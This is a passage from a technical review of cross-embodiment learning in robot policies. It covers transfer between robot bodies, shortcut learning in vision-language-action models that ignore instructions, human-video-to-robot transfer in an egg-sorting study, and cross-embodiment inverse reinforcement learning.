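Average success over all pairs rose from 34.6% to 35.4%, a gain of 0.83 percentage points, and the median gain was zero. Only 5% of pairs gained more than 10 points, and none gained more than 30. Success depended much more on the target than on the source, and for a given target, the scores with different sources varied by less than chance would predict. All the policies for one target were tested on the same 50 episodes, which makes their scores more alike, so small real differences between sources could have gone unnoticed, but a large effect of similarity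 could not have.

The preprint measures similarity between robots with 13 features, including mass, number of joints and reach. The correlation between distance on these features and transfer gain was 0.04, not distinguishable from zero. In a related experiment, a model used a robot's features to predict how much the robot would gain from the other 28 robots together. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the real gains, lower than the 0.83 obtained by using only whether the robot is an arm.

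The near-zero average could also arise if the method were unable to detect transfer, so the preprint includes a control. Each of three arms received a core that had learned either on that same arm or on one of the other two, followed by only five demonstrations. The gain was 12.1 points with a core from the same arm and 5.4 with a core from a different one, and the same-arm gain was larger in all ten repetitions. The method can therefore detect transfer. However, a core from the same arm had also learned the same task, so the extra gain may come as much from the shared task as from the shared body.

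### More robots or just more data

The same preprint challenges the idea that a policy learns better from a greater variety of robots. As the number of source robots increased, success rose from 57% to 94% on one new arm and from 75% to 94% on another. But each extra robot came with its own recordings, so the gains may have come from the larger amount of data.

Training on 10 episodes from each of six robots worked no better than training on 60 episodes from one robot. The average change was −2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.2 to +3.4. The preprint repeats the comparison with other totals. The table shows average success on robots that supplied no training data.

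| Total source episodes | One source robot | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43.6% | 37.7% | 42.6% |
| 60 | 51.0% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| 120 | 52.1% | 48.0% | 45.9% |

The preprint concludes that collecting more data from fewer robots is better. This is too strong, because the confidence interval for the difference between one robot and six includes zero at every total amount of data. The data show no benefit from using more robots, but they don't establish that it does harm. The preprint's criticism of earlier research on walking robots is more convincing. That research compared adding robots with adding data but, according to the preprint, did not hold the total amount of data fixed.

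### How far the negative result reaches

The preprint's title makes a general claim, but the experiments cover only imitation learning in simulation. According to the preprint, reinforcement learning may work differently. The fixed-volume comparison also stops at 120 episodes, whereas Open X-Embodiment has over a million recordings. None of the policies began as a model pretrained on images and text. The 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X scored 44.4% with such pretraining and 0% without it.

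The average of 0.83 points also depends on using one source robot at a time. When the core was trained on 28 robots together, new arms gained 39 points on average. The legged robots gained almost nothing, but they had less room to improve, since they already succeeded about 62% of the time without help, compared with about 12% for the arms. The arms' gain may well be due to the volume of data, but it shows that a core can help a new arm. The benefit of a core also depends on how much data the target robot has. In the control experiment, where the target arm had five demonstrations instead of 30, even a core from a different arm added 5.4 points.

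Results from large pretrained models contradict one part of the preprint and support another. RT-2-X clearly gained skills from another robot's data, so the claim that little carries over between robots is not true in general. But π0.5 gained almost nothing from a wider variety of bodies until the researchers paired the demonstrations, and Sridhar and colleagues saw only a small benefit from other robots' data without traces or other shared information. On present evidence, adding more kinds of robot is not enough by itself, and the policy also needs information about how one robot's movements relate to another's. This conclusion rests on a few experiments, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any transfer claim in their survey.

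The dispute is also partly about what "variety" means. The preprint varied the number of robots, whereas Yang, Finn and Sadigh found that variety helped mainly when it was in cameras and backgrounds. Data collected from many laboratories vary in both ways, so a policy trained on them may improve because the data include more kitchens rather than more robot arms.

### What the robots were trying to do

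A success rate on a new arm doesn't measure whether the policy followed the instruction. If a table holds a pot and a strawberry, and the recordings nearly always show someone putting the strawberry in the pot, a policy can ignore the instruction and still succeed. The preposition examples from RT-2-X come closer to testing this, because the scene stays the same while the instruction changes. But the 75.8% figure covers all the new skills together and doesn't measure how often the robot's actions depended on the wording.

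Pooled data may even make it easier for a policy to ignore the instruction. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell five of the Open X-Embodiment robots apart from camera images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, without error. Images that small show little more than the general colours of the scene. A policy could use the same cue to recognise which laboratory's recordings a scene resembles and then do what the robot in those recordings usually did, in which case it would have a separate habit for each robot and no shared goal.

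The test with five objects and a goal image rules out one such habit, because a policy that grasped the nearest object would often pick the wrong one. But Yang, Glossop and colleagues made each goal image by steering the arm to the finished position, so the image showed the place to reach as well as the object to take. The policy might have been heading for the place, like the two-joint arm that goes to (1, 1) whether or not the cup is there. Moving the object after taking the picture would show whether the policy was pursuing the object or the place, and doing so with an arm absent from the training data would test whether the same goal survives a change of body. Without such tests, a policy that has learned only the usual task for a scene can appear to understand instructions until someone asks for a different task in a familiar scene.

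## Robots that do a familiar task instead of the one requested

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, using a simulator with realistic copies of the scenes from two of the pooled datasets. They told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a cola can instead. Both tasks were in the training data. The spoon task comes from recordings of the WidowX arm, while the cola task occurs only in recordings of Google's robot.

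### How a scene predicts its task

Each laboratory recorded its own robot, usually doing a few tasks in a few places from a few camera angles. Xing and colleagues found that most of the pooled datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and that only 165 of the 182,158 tasks they counted appear in more than one dataset. The robot, background and camera angle therefore identify the laboratory, which usually narrows the possible tasks to a handful. If the policy can predict the recorded actions from the picture alone, training does not force it to use the instruction.

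In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained to act from the picture alone, with the instructions hidden, succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks. The same kind of model trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8%, so success rates in familiar scenes are a poor way to distinguish the two.

Xing and colleagues suggest that policies rely on the picture, even though the instruction also predicts the action, because images differ much more between laboratories than instructions do. The instructions all use similar phrases for picking things up and putting them down. Neural networks tend to learn simple, large differences first. The team shows mathematically that the more the datasets differ on a cue, the more that cue influences a linear model at the start of training. Their explanation for the reliance on pictures remains a hypothesis for large policies.

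Data from a single laboratory can have the same flaw. In recordings of a UR5 arm at Berkeley, people's activity changed the background at about the same times as the task changed, so the background predicts the task. The lighting in another dataset, Language Table, changed occasionally, but this does no harm because the changes were independent of the task.

### A measure of the link between scene and task

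Xing and colleagues describe the problem with two factors. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the instruction or the object's position, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits of uncertainty about one factor that disappear when someone learns the other. The team normalises it to run from 0, when the factors are independent, to 1, when each determines the other:

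Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Now take two datasets of equal size that share no values of either factor, and suppose that u and v are independent within each. The camera angle then reveals which dataset a recording comes from, but nothing more about the task. Identifying one of two equally large datasets takes 1 bit, so I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of u over both datasets is the average of its entropies within them, plus that same 1 bit, and likewise for v. Putting these values into the definition gives

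Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the summed entropy within the two datasets.

If each laboratory records one task from one angle, C = 0 and Ī = 1. The angle determines the task, so a policy can reproduce every recording without using the instructions. If each laboratory records two equally likely tasks from two equally likely angles, each of the four entropies is 1 bit, so C = 4 and Ī = 0.5. The angle narrows four tasks to two, and the policy needs the instruction or some other cue to choose between them. The value 0.5 describes the data and doesn't mean that a policy will rely on the angle half the time.

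Variety within each dataset lowers this measure but never removes the link. With 128 equally likely values of each factor in each dataset, C = 28 and Ī = 0.125, yet the dataset can still be identified from the angle every time. Only overlap between the datasets can remove the link. For overlapping datasets, Xing and colleagues give a second formula, an upper limit on Ī that falls to 0 when both datasets contain all the same tasks and angles.

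The second formula is wrong as stated because it ignores how often each laboratory uses each task and camera angle. Suppose both laboratories use tasks A and B and angles A and B. One uses task A 99% of the time and angle A 99% of the time, while the other uses task B 99% of the time and angle B 99% of the time. The formula gives a limit of 0, but the angle still predicts the task in 98% of recordings. The link between angle and task disappears only if both laboratories use the tasks, or the angles, in the same proportions.

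### Experiments with camera angles

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl started in one of up to ten places, such as a drawer or a shelf, and the instruction named the place. The team divided the places between two training sets and filmed each set from its own range of angles. They then tested the policies with the angles swapped.

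The team had removed a second bowl from the scene, so only one remained. A policy that relied on the camera angle would therefore reach for a place with no bowl, like the two-joint arm that goes to (1, 1) after the cup has moved.

The experiment compared three models: Diffusion Policy, which takes images as input but no instruction; MiniVLA, a small VLA; and π0, a VLA pretrained on large amounts of data from many robots. When the two training sets covered narrow ranges of angles that were far apart, all three models relied on the angle and never succeeded. Pretraining did not prevent this in π0. Widening the range within each set, or reducing the distance between the two ranges, made the models rely less on the angle and brought some success. Including more bowl positions in each set helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction to indicate what mattered.

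Adding camera angles to the training data helps only if each task appears from several of them, and can otherwise lower success. MiniVLA learned ten tasks from two angles, with five tasks for each angle. When training used ten angles instead, one for each task, success in the swapped test fell to zero. With two angles, the angle only narrowed the choice to five tasks, but with ten it identified the task exactly. If all tasks are equally common, this change raises Ī, the normalised mutual information between angle and task, from 0.46 to 1.

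The team then trained π0 further on a real arm with two cameras. They used 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed only by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on a plate, filmed only by the right. Both bags were always on the table. In the test, the policy received each instruction with the view from the camera that had not filmed that task.

People watched videos of the trials and scored each one from 0 to 1. A trial scored 1 if the arm clearly went for the bag associated with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, for example if it reached between the two bags, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

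| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Xing and colleagues call the recordings of the third object a bridge between the two datasets. If these recordings made up half of each camera's total, Ī would fall from 1 to 0.4. They worked even though they never showed the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. A policy could still have reproduced all the recordings by using the instruction to tell when the third object was requested and the camera to choose between the two bags. Using the instruction every time is presumably easier to learn.

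The third object also came with extra demonstrations, which might have helped regardless of the overlap. The synthetic views count against this explanation, because they required no new demonstrations and still reduced reliance on the shortcut. With ten trials per condition, however, the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 is weak evidence of a real effect.

### From the camera to the body

These experiments show a habit that depends on the camera, which is part of a robot's embodiment. They don't test whether the shape of the arm can trigger a habit in the same way, because Xing and colleagues used the same arm in both datasets of each controlled experiment.

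Other experiments found the same effect with backgrounds. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf vertically or horizontally, depending on whether another book lay on top. Most demonstrations of the horizontal pull had a white background. When the policy was tested against a white background, it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall, succeeding 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%.

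In the spoon test, by contrast, the robot, background and camera angle all belonged to a particular laboratory, and any of them could have led the policies to the cola can. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which cues such policies use. The robot's body is a plausible cue, since the arm is usually in the picture. But body and viewpoint may have different effects, since Yang and colleagues found that variety in viewpoints helped a new robot much more than variety in bodies. A direct test would put two different arms at the same table under the same camera, teach each a different task and then swap their instructions.

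*π0.7* (2026), which describes a newer VLA in the same series as π0 and π0.5, provides the strongest evidence that a policy need not be limited to the tasks it usually performs with a given body. The model's developers had recorded laundry folding mostly on a small two-armed robot, and never on a pair of larger, heavier UR5e arms. π0.7 still folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs.

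People steering the small robot had often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but on the UR5e π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. The policy therefore carried over more than a path in task space. The test shows that π0.7 can do the task with a different body, but not whether it folds a shirt because it was asked to or because it sees one on a table.

### Tests with changed instructions in 2026

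In 2026, several teams kept the scene the same and changed the request. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave vision-language-action models (VLAs) a new but feasible task in simulated scenes from their training. They scored each model on both the requested task and the one it had learned in that scene.

| Model | Did the requested task | Did the scene's usual task |
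|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The same team ran the original tests without any instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 98.2% of the time on a set of tasks where each scene had its own target object, but only 10.0% of the time on a set where all tasks shared one scene. An ordinary benchmark score may therefore contain almost no information about whether a policy follows instructions.

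Newer designs have the same problem. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. When asked for another visible object, the four models went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the old target 80.8% of the time and the requested one 10.8%. Yet a simple classifier could usually read the requested object from the models' internal activity, so the instruction had reached the network but did not determine what the arm did.

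An arm that goes to the wrong object might be following the scene or going to a place it associates with the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made two changes to distinguish these explanations and recorded where the gripper first closed.

| Change | Follows the scene | Recalls a place from the instruction | Finds the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested object trades places with another | old place | old place | new place |
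| Same scene, but a different object requested | place of the scene's usual target | where the requested object stood in training | where the requested object is now |

After the objects swapped places, five of the six vision-language-action models (VLAs) tested almost always went to where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in its new place in 42 of 200 trials. When the request named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place they had learned for that scene, while π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

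This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly goes for the scene's old target. Both results could be right if the old target is sometimes in the place π0.5 associates with the new object. The two teams may also have used differently trained versions of the model.

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside π0.5, where the instruction can affect the action through the image, by helping the network find the named object, or directly. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the cross maze, silencing the caudate nucleus similarly allowed a rat's memory of the place to control its choice. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed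 the conflict. Strengthening the image route while suppressing the direct one raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% on a larger set of trials, without further training.

A policy can still ignore instructions when the scene gives no clue to the task. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a real-robot test in which six tasks shared the same arrangement of four objects. The unmodified policy, VLA-Adapter, made the same motion whatever the instruction and never succeeded. A version that connected language to action differently succeeded in 50% of trials with the original instructions and 40% with reworded ones.

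Instructions about how to do a task work poorly too. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran failed attempts by three general VLAs. The policies succeeded 28.2% of the time with only a new random seed, 12.8% with advice that addressed the failure, and 11.8% with the opposite advice. Training on descriptions of each movement raised the share of trials in which the arms moved in the advised direction from about 53% to about 84%, but did not consistently raise the success rate.

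Researchers asked π0.7 to reverse what its training data showed by putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. It did this much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It could also move food from the microwave to the fridge, although all the recordings showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. For that task, it needed pictures of the next step, which another model generated from the instruction. Turning words into an image of the desired result may help compensate for the weak link between words and actions.

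The tests by Fang, Jiang, Zhang and Park did not include π0.7. Many of their simulated trials used models fine-tuned on small datasets in which each scene appears with its usual task, so the results partly reflect that fine-tuning. A few extra demonstrations can reduce the problem. In their tests on a real arm, π0.5 never put a cup in a basket on request when its fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations of that task. It succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with one demonstration and 8 of 10 with two.

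### Whether this is goal misgeneralization

These policies learned by imitation, so only Shah and colleagues' definition can apply to them. It requires that the policy was capable of the requested task and that its behaviour fits some other goal.

In the real-arm experiment with the two bags, π0 was capable of the requested task, because it had already learned to put both bags on the plate with that arm. A new camera view could have destroyed the skill, as turning the image upside down did for Shah and colleagues' agent, but demonstrations with a third object were enough to raise success to 75%. Fang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they removed only the scene's usual target, average success on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the policies had been capable of the requested task in many of the failed trials.

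The case of the spoon and the cola can is probably goal misgeneralization, but the evidence is incomplete. The policies had learned the spoon task from recordings of the WidowX arm, but Xing and colleagues did not test whether the policies could do it in the cola scene with the can removed. If a policy could not have moved the spoon there, its failure would count as a capability failure.

It is also unclear which goal the behaviour fits. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a policy that had chosen the wrong object kept tracking it after it was no longer in its usual position. This fits the goal of picking up that object and is more than replaying a movement. But most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested closed the gripper at the old position, on whatever object was now there. The proxy for these models was a place, which strengthens Hadshar's objection that such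 behaviour may be only a rule of thumb.

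## Teaching a robot a sorting rule through human demonstrations

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested whether a robot could sort white and brown eggs into separate cartons when only people had demonstrated the sorting, with their own hands. The robot recordings only showed eggs going into cartons. By contrast, the policies that picked up a cola can when told to move a spoon had learned from robots doing both tasks. The researchers on the egg study work at the Georgia Institute of Technology and at Physical Intelligence, the company that develops π0.5.

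### From a human hand to a gripper

First-person video, which researchers call egocentric, is much cheaper to record than robot demonstrations, because people can simply wear a camera while they work. Some researchers use such video to learn a reward for the robot to pursue. Kareer and colleagues instead treated the human as one more kind of robot and converted the video into the format of their robot recordings:

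1. A person wears a phone on the head and a small camera on the palm side of each wrist, and repeats the task many times. The team recorded five hours of egg sorting and three hours of each of three other tasks.
2. Software reconstructs the movement of the head and the positions of 17 points on each hand.
3. From points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, the software computes the position and orientation of an imaginary end effector. An action is a movement of this end effector from its current position, as it is for the robot. The head's movement stands in for the movement of the robot's wheels.
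4. The team labels each short stage in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle". These are the *subtask labels*.
5. The team fine-tunes π0.5 on equal parts of human data and robot data from the most similar task. The policy learns to predict the subtask label and the next movements, in the same way for both.

The human recordings contain no command for opening or closing the gripper, because it is hard to tell from video how far open a hand is. The policy could learn that command only from robot data.

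### Sorting the eggs

In the test, the robot faces a bowl with six white and six brown eggs and two cartons that hold six each. It scores a point for every white egg in the left carton and every brown egg in the right one, and a point for closing each carton.

After fine-tuning on robot data alone, the policy put 57% of the eggs in the correct carton, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the human video raised this to 78%. A policy would get the same score by following the rule for 56% of the eggs and guessing for the rest, so the robot had only partly learned the rule.

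This is unusually direct evidence that a task rule carried over from one body to another. When RT-2-X gained skills from another robot's recordings, it might only have learned what the objects looked like. Here, a policy that could recognise eggs would still need to learn which carton to use, and only the human video contained that information. Since the gripper commands came only from robots, the policy combined a sorting rule from humans with a skill from robots.

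However, the human video must also have helped the robot get eggs into the cartons, because better sorting cannot explain all of the improvement. On average, the robot placed four more eggs correctly with the video. The robot-only policy placed 5.4 eggs correctly at 57% accuracy, which means it placed only nine or ten altogether. At 78% accuracy, the improved policy had to place nearly all 12 eggs to get four more right.

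In a later version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. In a reasoning failure, the robot attempts the wrong subtask or places an object in the wrong location. In a dexterity failure, it attempts the right subtask but fumbles it. In the egg trials, dexterity failures fell from 43% to 15%, but reasoning failures fell only from 52% to 50%, which looks odd for a policy that had just learned a sorting rule. Perhaps a single misplaced egg counted as a reasoning failure, and a robot that drops fewer eggs has more chances to misplace one. Sorting accuracy is the better measure of whether the robot learned the rule, but the failure counts show that the human demonstrations also taught it something about careful movement.

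### Other rooms, objects and tools

The three other main tests used tasks that robots had demonstrated elsewhere or with other objects.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | the test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |

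The first two scores are success rates, and the third is the share of nine items that the robot put in the correct bin. In these tasks, human video mainly reduced reasoning failures, for example from 39% to 6% of trials with the spice rack. Dexterity failures rose from 12% to 26% with the dresser, perhaps because the robot now more often reached the steps that require dexterity. The people had worked in the same rooms where the robot was later tested, so the policy may have learned only where things are in those rooms.

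In a harder task, the robot had to sort tools into the two compartments of a toolbox and latch the lids. The robot demonstrations included the separate movements, but only human demonstrations combined them in this way. Human video raised the robot's task-progress score by 59 percentage points.

Kareer and colleagues also compared human video with robot demonstrations of the test tasks. Human video worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot for the eggs and the dresser, but the target robot's data worked much better for clearing the table. On that task they tried 400 demonstrations from a different arm, the UR5. Both the UR5 data and the human video improved on the baseline, but neither matched the target robot's data. They conclude that human-to-robot transfer resembles transfer between robots. However, they used 7.45 hours of UR5 data and about three hours of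 human video, so this comparison does not show how much each helps per hour.

### Subtasks and movements

The robot could learn a rule from people through the subtask labels or through the movements. On the spice and dresser tasks, π0.5 first writes a subtask and then predicts movements to carry it out. The team trained each stage with and without human data and tried all four combinations. The robot did best when both stages were trained with human data.

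Either stage could fail when only the other had learned from people. When only the subtask stage had, it could write "put the necklace in the jewelry box", but the movement stage sometimes put the necklace in the organizer next to it. When only the movement stage had, the subtask stage often kept writing "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had picked it up.

The egg test did not use the subtask stage, so Kareer and colleagues conclude that the sorting must have come through movement prediction. That is right about the test itself, but the subtask labels may still have helped during training, because the same network learned to predict them. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, traces likewise helped policies that never had to draw a trace in the test. Kareer's team could check whether the labels helped by training on the egg videos without them.

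If the robot learned the rule from demonstrated movements, it may have learned only to link the sight of a white egg with a path to the left, without any separate representation of sorting.

### The threshold

In Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Kareer and colleagues repeated their four main tests with six versions of the model, which used the same human data and differed only in their robot pretraining. One had no robot pretraining. Four had learned from 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, using only the target types of robot. The sixth had all of this data and data from many other robots.

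Human video did not help with 0% or 25% of the pretraining data, but it clearly helped with 75% and 100%, and data from other robots increased the gain. On the egg task, the robot-only policy stopped improving after about 60% of the pretraining data, while the policy with human video continued to improve. Kareer and colleagues call this *emergence*, meaning that an ability appears only above a certain scale, and describe a "critical threshold" of diversity.

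The overall trend is convincing, but the evidence for a threshold is less so. The team ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment. For a success rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points, and of 11 to 16 points for the difference between two policies. A gain of five points at 25% pretraining would have been too small to detect, so a steady rise could easily look like a threshold. The amount of robot data also grew with its variety, which confounds the two, as in earlier studies of pooled robot data.

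### Overlap inside the network

To explain the trend, the team looked at how the network represents human and robot images. They averaged 200 of the outputs the network computes from each image and plotted the results with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. Without robot pretraining, human and robot images formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied.

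Overlap in the t-SNE plot means that the network represents many human images much as it represents robot images, but it does not show which features the images share. A network that detected only eggs and cartons and ignored the hand would produce the same overlap without representing the sorting rule. t-SNE also distorts distances, so the gap between two groups on the plot is a poor measure of how different they are. The plot cannot show that overlap causes transfer, since varied pretraining might produce both. A more informative test would be to change the network's representation of an egg's colour and see whether the robot then chose the other carton.

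Other experiments suggest that transfer does not require human and robot representations to overlap. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. It measured the separation between human and robot representations as the distance between their averages, divided by the spread within each group. As the human data grew, this separation shrank in a VLA but not consistently in a world-action model. Yet both models became better at predicting the wrist movements of a real two-armed robot, with errors falling by 20.2% and 18.8%. The gains were mostly in the path of the hand, since predictions of finger positions and wrist rotation did not consistently improve.

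Sharing too much of a network between human and robot data can harm the robot's performance. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If a network represents a person's view and a robot's view of an object identically, a shared output layer must produce the same action for both. But people in everyday videos move differently from robots, so the same action cannot be right for both. In the paper's experiments, a policy with shared action layers succeeded in 17.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for a policy with separate action layers for humans and robots.

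### Thousands of hours of human video

Li and colleagues also provide the clearest exception to the threshold. Their policy had no robot pretraining, and their human data was 28 hours of ordinary cooking, unrelated to the robot's tasks. They tested the policy on six tasks with new objects and backgrounds.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
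| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

Here the benefit of human video shrank as the robot data grew, whereas in Kareer and colleagues' experiments it increased. The results probably differ because the studies added different kinds of robot data. More demonstrations of the same task can replace human video, while varied data from other tasks seems to help a policy use it. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* that a few human demonstrations nearly doubled performance in unfamiliar environments when robot data was scarce.

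Other teams have replaced most of the robot pretraining with human video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of it, then fine-tuned the model on at most 100 robot demonstrations per task. As they increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average score for task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 without levelling off. The model's error in predicting human hand movements followed

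L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours of video, but the formula would then give an impossible negative error at 20,000 hours. If D is in thousands of hours, the formula gives sensible values, from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

Several later results point the same way:

- *HumanScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on human video led to better performance in unfamiliar conditions than pretraining on robot data, whose benefit levelled off earlier.
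- In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), performance on four real tasks improved at every step from 0 to 7,831 hours of human video, with the robot data fixed.
- According to *ZEGO* (2026), the developers of the Dyna-2 model went from a thousand to a million hours, which raised average performance on 14 real tasks from 20% to 53%.

A policy may therefore need a large amount of varied robot data when it has only a few hours of human video and no parts designed for each body, but learning from people does not generally require it. Variety still matters, but it can come from the human data. Li and colleagues' 28 hours of cooking worked better than 145 hours of laboratory recordings, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also finds that diversity improves results separately from the number of hours.

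Some link between the two bodies still seems necessary when robot data is very scarce. Zheng and colleagues trained their robot on a new task with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It folded shirts in 88% of trials, but only after an extra training stage that used about 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data, collected as people and robots did similar tasks at matching tables. Models that skipped either this stage or the human pretraining failed. This agrees with the finding that paired demonstrations help one robot arm learn from another.

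These scaling experiments provide little evidence about whether robots can learn rules from people, because the robots had at least one demonstration of nearly every task. They measured how much human experience improves a skill, whereas the egg experiment tested whether a robot could learn from people what to do.

### Colour, side or order

*Ego-Pi* (Kim, Wang et al., 2025) applied the idea of the egg test to a humanoid robot sorting tomatoes. The robot demonstrations showed tomatoes being put into one bowl, while the human demonstrations showed them being sorted by colour into two. Adding human data raised the success rate from 40% to 92%. The policy trained only on robot data often just used the nearest bowl.

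The same team reports that a robot learned to pack heavy items first, but people had only demonstrated packing a small box before a toy bear. The robot's 90% success rate fits "heavy things first", "rigid things first" and "the box before the bear" equally well. Testing the robot with a heavy bear and an empty cardboard box would distinguish the first rule from the other two.

The egg test similarly leaves unclear which rule the robot learned. Its score measures whether white eggs go left and brown eggs go right, so a robot that separated the colours perfectly but swapped the cartons would get no points for sorting. A policy that scores well might have learned that each colour has a side, or that eggs of the same colour belong together. If the people in the videos usually began with the white eggs, it might instead have learned to pick white eggs first and fill the left carton first, without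 connecting colour to a carton.

A small change would distinguish between these possibilities. The experimenter puts one brown egg in the left carton and one white egg in the right, then offers the robot a single egg. The table shows where that egg should go.

| Egg offered | Each colour has a side | Same colours together | Left carton first |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | left | right | left |
| Brown | right | left | left |

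Each possibility predicts a different pair of choices. Further trials could remove other cues. For example, if the brown eggs in the videos were larger, the trials could use large white eggs and small brown ones. Placing both cartons to the right of the bowl would show whether the robot takes white eggs to a carton or just moves them left, as it would if it had copied the path of the demonstrator's hand.

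Kareer and colleagues ran none of these tests, so their result shows that the robot learned from people where to put each egg, but not in what form it learned this. Another useful test would be to ask the robot to put the brown eggs on the left. Since π0.5 often ignored changed requests in familiar scenes, it might keep sorting the eggs as the people in the videos did.

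## Learning a reward from one body and using it in another

In the egg experiment, software converted the path of a person's hand into gripper movements for the policy to reproduce. Researchers can instead use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour. They use videos of the task to infer how to score progress, then train the new robot by reinforcement learning to raise that score with whatever movements its body allows, rather than to copy the demonstrator's movements.

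A reward can be defined without reference to limbs. *f-IRL* (2020) inferred a reward from 16 runs by a simulated four-legged "ant" and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. The second ant propped itself on the disabled legs and crawled forwards, with a gait very different from the healthy ant's.

Learning a reward from one body and using it in another is the most direct attempt to transfer a goal without the path taken to reach it. But the new robot optimizes whatever the learned reward measures, which may be only a proxy for completing the task.

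### Why several demonstrators help

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported a method for learning rewards that still work when the dynamics (how actions affect the world) change. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) write in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* that the same work showed learned rewards are often entangled with the dynamics.

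Someone who watches the two-joint arm reach the cup at (1, 1) could infer a reward for joint angles of 0 and 90 degrees or a reward for having the hand at (1, 1). Both rewards fit the demonstration, but only the second would still bring an arm with a shorter second link to the cup. Watching both arms reach the cup rules out the first reward, because the arms use different joint angles.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results that rewards can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its method chooses which dynamics to observe next and needs significantly fewer demonstrations. But if the cup is always at the point (1, 1), demonstrations from any number of different arms cannot show whether the goal is the cup or that point.

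### Matching videos by stage of progress

Researchers had learned rewards from videos of people before *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). That paper introduced a widely used test for learning rewards from several different bodies and gave the problem its usual name, cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning.

XIRL trains a network, the encoder, to turn each video frame into a list of 32 numbers, called its *embedding*. The training method, *temporal cycle-consistency*, needs no labels for the body, the actions or the stage of the task:

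1. Pick a frame from one video, such as frame 4 of a stick pushing blocks.
2. Compute its counterpart in a second video by averaging the embeddings of all that video's frames. A frame at distance d from the chosen one gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²), so similar frames count most.
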